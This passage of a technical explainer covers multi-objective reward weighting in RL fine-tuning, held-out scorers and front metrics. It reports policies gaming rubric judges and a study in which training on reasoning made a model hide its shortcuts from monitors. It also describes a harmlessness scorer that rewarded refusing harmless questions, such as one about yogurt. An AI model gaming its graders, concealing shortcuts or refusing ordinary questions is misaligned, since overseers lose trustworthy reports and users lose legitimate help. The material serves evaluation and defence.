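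Those two rewards had equal weights, which avoids a weakness in the formula. Suppose one reward has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1, and each of two rollouts earns a different one. The totals are 2 and 1, and the correlation is −1, so the correlations add up to zero. The published code adds a millionth to this sum before taking the square root, so the denominator is 0.001 and the advantages are about ±500. GRPO would give ±0.71, as would GDPO before its batch step. A developer who uses CorrGRPO on conflicting rewards with unequal weights should cap the advantages.

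### Shifting weight away from rewards that are nearly full

Once almost every answer is short enough, a developer may want the policy to concentrate on getting more of them right. GDPO doesn't make that shift, because a nearly satisfied reward keeps its full spread in any group where one rollout misses it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each weight by a power of the room left for improvement:

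$$\tilde w_k=w_k\,(1-s_k)^\gamma$$

Here $s_k$ is the average reward in the current batch, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. When $\gamma=0$, the method is GDPO. Suppose the length reward averages 0.95 and correctness averages 0.40. With equal starting weights and $\gamma=0.75$, the new weights are 0.11 for length and 0.68 for correctness, so length has 13% of the total weight instead of half.

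This can reverse the direction of an update. A short, wrong answer with a normalized score of +1.5 for length and −1 for correctness gets +0.5 under GDPO, so training makes it more likely. With the new weights it gets −0.52. In this example the sign changes once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.16.

The method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, each based on one training run. It produced more over-length answers in 10 of them, though never more than 1.7%. Another experiment compared several ways of adjusting rewards on a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with two or three runs each. SAW and DVAO set the weights or scaling according to how much each reward varies. GD²PO discards conflicted rollouts.

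| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma=0.75$ | 49.9% | 856 |

The two most accurate trained models also wrote the longest answers, so much of their lead over GDPO may come from a looser limit on length. The comparison with SAW is fairer because the lengths match, but the 2.5-point gap is close to the variation between runs (standard deviations of 2.1 and 1.7). The average also doesn't show the large loss on AIME, which has the hardest problems and where accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 28.3%. Wang and colleagues also ran GRPO, which scored 33.2%, but that run added a format reward and a drift penalty, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the advantage formula.

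The correction assumes that the policy can reach the top of each scale. To test this, the researchers set the length reward to zero for a fixed 30% of responses, whatever their length. This capped the average reward at about 0.7, so length always kept at least 41% of its original weight. In single runs, accuracy fell by 2.1 points, less than with GDPO (5.9) or DVAO (10.2). A developer still shouldn't treat an unreachable maximum as room for improvement.

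This method suits safety scores poorly, because they matter most when nearly every response already passes. Suppose harmlessness averages 0.98 and helpfulness 0.50, and one rollout in a group of 16 is dangerous but one standard deviation more helpful than average. GDPO gives it −3.87 for harmlessness and +1 for helpfulness, a total of −2.87. With $\gamma=0.75$ the total becomes +0.39, so training makes similar dangerous answers more likely. The weight on harmlessness would rise again as the average fell, but only after the policy had become less safe.

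### MOA: one leading dimension at a time

MOA, the method that Liao and colleagues developed for role-playing characters, also changes the weights during training, but favours whichever dimension is improving fastest. At each step it does the following:

1. Fit a straight line to each dimension's recent average scores, and predict the current average.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual average. Call the difference $u_d$.
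3. Give each dimension a weight proportional to $e^{\beta u_d}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour the leader. The dimension with the largest weight becomes the *pivot*.
4. Find the largest set of rollouts whose order on the pivot matches their order on the weighted total.
5. Normalize the weighted totals as in GRPO, and set the advantage of every rollout outside that set to zero.

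The last two steps stop the policy from learning from a rollout that scores low on the pivot but has a high total. Suppose helpfulness is the pivot for the wasp-nest answers and the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The two orders match, apart from a tie on helpfulness, so MOA keeps all four rollouts. The dangerous answer gets the highest advantage, +1.15, and the compromise gets +0.73. If harmlessness is the pivot at the next step, with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the dangerous answer gets −1.18, the refusal +1.18 and the compromise +0.78. Only the compromise gains much over the two steps, which is a good outcome, but it depends on both dimensions being used as the pivot.

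A dimension becomes the pivot by beating its own recent trend, so an easy reward such as length could become the pivot early in training, when a developer would want correctness to be the pivot. Liao and colleagues offer a proof that their weights produce faster immediate improvement than equal weights. The proof relies on an approximation for small $\beta$, and the gain is positive only if the dimensions that beat their trends also have the larger gradients.

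The ablation suggests that the pivot and the filter add little. On a role-playing test scored from 1 to 5, ordinary GRPO averaged 4.34. Having the model think in character before replying, and mixing in responses from a stronger model, raised the average to 4.70. Adding the pivot and the filter raised it to 4.75, so they account for about an eighth of the total gain.

Discarding conflicting rollouts did not help in the mathematics comparison either, where GD²PO was less accurate than GDPO. Some of the discarded rollouts are good, such as those that made exactly the right tool calls but reasoned more briefly than the rest of their group.

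### Matching the method to the rewards

A developer can choose between these methods before training by sampling 16 rollouts for each of a few hundred prompts. For each score, the developer calculates the average, the spread within a prompt compared with the scoring noise, and the within-prompt correlation with the other scores.

| Pattern in the sample | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
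| Reliable scores with very different spreads | GDPO | Equal spreads may give minor rewards too much influence |
| A score that varies little beyond its noise | Leave it out, or use GDPO with a floor on the standard deviation | The floor may hide rare but real failures |
| An easy reward that is worthless unless a harder one is met | Gated reward | No signal if too few rollouts pass the gate |
| An easy reward near its maximum, where small lapses are harmless | Saturation-aware weights | Lapses become more common |
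| Several scores that nearly always agree | Merge them, or use CorrGRPO | CorrGRPO still lets the repeated quality outweigh the others |
| Two scores that favour opposite rollouts | A gate, or weights chosen deliberately | The choice may be wrong for some prompts |

More than one pattern can apply at once. For example, a gated length reward rises with correctness by construction, so the two scores overlap and GDPO will reinforce a short correct answer for both. The patterns also change as the policy improves. A reward that varied widely at the start may be nearly constant a few hundred steps later, when GDPO starts to magnify its noise. The developer should therefore log every score separately and repeat the measurements during training. Plain GRPO on rescaled scores is a sensible baseline for most of these methods, because several of the published gains are small enough to be explained by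 better scaling or longer answers.

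## Testing the trained model with other scorers

Training raises the scores used as rewards, so a higher score afterwards is weak evidence that the answers got better. The policy may only have learned to produce responses that the scorer rates highly. Developers therefore score the trained policy again with a *held-out scorer*, which measures the same dimension but was not used in training.

The gain on a held-out scorer is usually smaller than the gain on the training scorer, even when training has worked properly. Suppose the training scorer's marks correlate at 0.6 with true quality, and training shifts the policy towards responses that score two standard deviations higher. If the relationship is linear, true quality rises by only $0.6\times2=1.2$ standard deviations. It is more worrying if the held-out score falls while the training score keeps rising, because this suggests that the policy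 now writes responses for which the training scorer's marks no longer track quality.

Gao and colleagues showed this rise and fall for single reward models in 2023. The same year, Moskovitz and colleagues studied sums of several reward models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Pushing any of the rewards past a certain level made the text worse. That level depended on how the rewards correlated, so a developer can't find it by testing each reward alone. They used Lagrange multipliers to hold each reward near its useful level, much as *Safe RLHF* limits harm.

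### A scorer that rewarded refusing to discuss yogurt

Lee and colleagues re-scored the responses from every method they compared, using a second, held-out reward model for each objective. MAESTRO, their single policy that reads weights from its prompt, still had the best front. But the test exposed a fault in the harmlessness scorer used to train every method. On Anthropic's assistant data, policies set to favour harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training scorer gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out scorer gave them negative ones.

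Invented scores show how such a fault can look like a conflict between objectives.

| Response to the yogurt question | Helpfulness | Harmlessness, training scorer | Harmlessness, held-out scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the benefits | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Refuses | −1 | 2 | −1 |

With the training scorer, neither response dominates the other, so the developer sees a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The held-out scorer rates the answer higher on both dimensions, so the same prompt, policy and responses no longer show a trade-off.

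In the re-scored plots, the half of each front that favoured harmlessness got worse on both dimensions. This is a warning sign, because in a real trade-off the policy would become more harmless as it became less helpful.

The fault probably comes from the training data, because Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons often favoured refusals and contained few ordinary questions. The prompts in BeaverTails are harmful, so refusing them is usually right, and Lee and colleagues regard that dataset as the cleaner test.

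The same scorer produced the low agreement between helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's data, where the two reward models ranked only 26% of response pairs in the same order. Some of that disagreement may come from ordinary questions on which the scorer prefers an evasive reply. Recomputing the agreement with the held-out scorers would show how much of it does.

Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt, did far worse in the re-scoring. Its Pareto front collapsed on both datasets under the held-out scorers, which suggests the policy had overfit to two particular reward models. Lee and colleagues show this only in plots and use one held-out model per objective, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

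A held-out scorer is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the scorer used in training. A second model trained on the same harmlessness comparisons might have rewarded the yogurt refusals too. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges agreed with one another more than with people on all seven sets of answers with graded scales. On HelpSteer2, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated many of the same errors. A training judge and a held-out judge may therefore agree because they share a mistake, and only people or a program check can rule that out.

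### Measuring a whole front

A policy that takes preference weights in its prompt has an average reward vector for each weighting, and researchers summarize these vectors with a few numbers. The table compares three invented policies. Each pair gives average helpfulness, then average harmlessness. A *return* is the score weighted as the user requested.

| Policy | Scores when helpfulness has weight 1, 0.5 and 0 | Hypervolume | Average return | Worst return | Gap |
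|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | (8, 2), (5, 5), (2, 8) | 37 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Ignores the weights | (6.2, 6.2) every time | 38.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Reverses the weights | (2, 8), (5, 5), (8, 2) | 37 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

*Hypervolume* is the area between the front and a reference point, here (0, 0). For the first policy, it is the total area of three strips: $2\times8+3\times5+3\times2=37$. The policy that does the opposite of what users request has the same hypervolume, because the measure doesn't depend on which weights produced which point.

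The result also depends on the reference point. Moving it to (−2, −2) gives the first policy 73 and the second 67.2, which reverses their order. Lee and colleagues placed their reference point slightly below the lowest scores of any method in the comparison, so adding one very bad method could change how the others rank.

The *worst-case return* is the lowest return among the weightings tested. It reveals a neglected weighting that an average would hide. But the policy that ignores its instructions has the best worst-case return in the table. The measure also depends on the scales of the rewards. For example, subtracting 5 from every harmlessness score would lower the returns of weightings that favour harmlessness, even if the responses stayed the same.

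The *preference gap* is the difference between the best and worst returns. A small gap can mean that the policy performs well on every weighting, performs badly on every weighting or ignores the weights. A large gap doesn't prove that the policy neglects some weightings, since some may have higher achievable returns than others. On Reddit summaries, Rewards-in-Context had the smallest gap of the five methods, 1.324, but its average return was only 0.331. Panacea had the largest gap, 3.139, and the highest average return, 0.670. Lee and colleagues therefore consider the gap together with the worst return and the plotted front.

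None of these measures can reveal a faulty scorer. If the harmlessness model gives high scores for refusing harmless questions, a policy that refuses more of them may improve its hypervolume and its worst return.

### One average for two goals

Some researchers average the share of harmless responses with the win rate for helpfulness, which can hide a large drop in safety. The safety-trained model of Xu and colleagues gave harmless responses to 90.4% of harmful requests and had a win rate of 35.9%, for an average of 63.2%. After further training on all the helpfulness pairs, its win rate rose to 72.3% and its harmless rate fell to 56.5%, so the average rose slightly, to 64.4%.

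The win rate and the harmless rate also aren't on a common scale. Comparing the same policy with a stronger opponent lowers its win rate but doesn't change its harmless rate. MORA's headline averages combine these two kinds of percentage.

A policy that refused every request would have a harmless rate of 100% and a win rate near zero, for an average of about 50%. That is slightly higher than the 48.4% average of the untrained starting model in these experiments. Reporting the harmless rate and win rate separately would show that the policy is useless.

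### Gaming the judge, and gaming the rubric

A policy trained on rubric scores can exploit either the judge's mistakes or gaps in the list of criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using GRPO and either a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then checked the judge's verdicts with three frontier models from different companies, none of which had been used in training.

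The *exploitation rate* measures mistakes by the judge. At each checkpoint, the judge credits the policy with some criteria it had not met at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three frontier models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
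| GPT-OSS-120B | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

The exploitation rate could have risen without more gaming. Suppose the judge wrongly awards 10 new credits at every checkpoint, while real improvements fall from 15 to 5 as the policy runs out of easy gains. The rate then climbs from 40% to 67%. A separate test on HealthBench gives better evidence of harm. The medical policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at its last checkpoint.

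The judge's most common mistake, about a third of the 53,447 false credits, was to give credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion. For example, if a rubric about wasp nests required advice to wait until dusk and wear protective clothing, the judge might give full credit for the dusk advice alone. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

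A developer can look for the point where progress stops without running a panel of judges. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses to each of 300 questions, and measured how much less probable those responses became when they removed the rubric. A small difference means that the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in its prompt. In both runs with the weaker judge, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training score kept rising until about the end of training. The measure can't detect gaps in the rubric itself, because a policy can learn a bad rubric as readily as a good one.

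Those gaps affected the results even with the stronger judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the same answers without the rubrics. They also rated five qualities of the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
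| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubric weights may explain the apparent conflict between completeness and correctness in this table. The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on errors or other things it should avoid, so they did little to discourage false claims. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Some of the conflict may be real, since every extra claim could be wrong. Training with more weight on errors would show how much remains, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not run that experiment. They also trained only once per setting, and models rather than people made the comparisons without rubrics.

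In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline during training. Every 20 steps, they had two models grade the same answers to questions from outside the training set. One was GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. For a medical model with 8 billion parameters, both judges' scores rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On scientific questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

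This pattern could arise if a judge's errors change as the policy changes, but not if the judge is always too lenient by the same amount, because both curves would then still move together. The researchers therefore also checked which criteria the training judge had wrongly credited and found that template-like answers were earning the credit.

The remedy is to drop a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so the policy can't rely on any one of them. All rollouts of a prompt are scored on the same shortened rubric, because GRPO compares them with one another. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones.

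Stopping early would have helped more than dropout. The ordinary scientific run peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the later average with dropout. But a scorer used to decide when to stop is no longer fully held out, so the developer needs another one for the final test.

Other researchers study the problem or try to prevent it before it appears in a real training run. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a policy begins to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

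### Training that hid the shortcuts

Training can also teach a policy to conceal its shortcuts, the tricks that earn reward without properly doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training acts directly on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

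The 36.4% is a share of the shortcuts, not of all solutions. As a rough example, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 unmentioned. A 26% increase would bring the total to 126 at the end, with 36.4% of them, or about 46, unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The solutions were the held-out evidence. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

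The same risk arises whenever a developer scores a dimension from a model's statements about itself. For instance, a policy rewarded for admitting uncertainty could learn to add a standard disclaimer to every answer, including those unlikely to be wrong. Checking whether the disclaimers coincide with actual errors would reveal this.

### What to report

1. Give each dimension its own figure, before and after training, along with the average length of the answers. For a policy that follows weights, plot the whole front and label each point with the weights that produced it.
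2. Test refusals on harmful requests, on ordinary questions like the one about yogurt, and on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill weeds. Report the three refusal rates separately.
3. Re-score the same responses with a held-out scorer for every dimension, and state what data it learned from. Do this at several checkpoints, because a single test at the end can miss an earlier peak.
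4. Have people read a random sample of responses, and a second sample on which the training and held-out scorers disagree most. The first sample estimates how common a fault is, and the second helps to find it. If people find no fault in 100 random responses, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and report the spread between runs. Testing one trained policy on more prompts measures that policy more precisely, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result.
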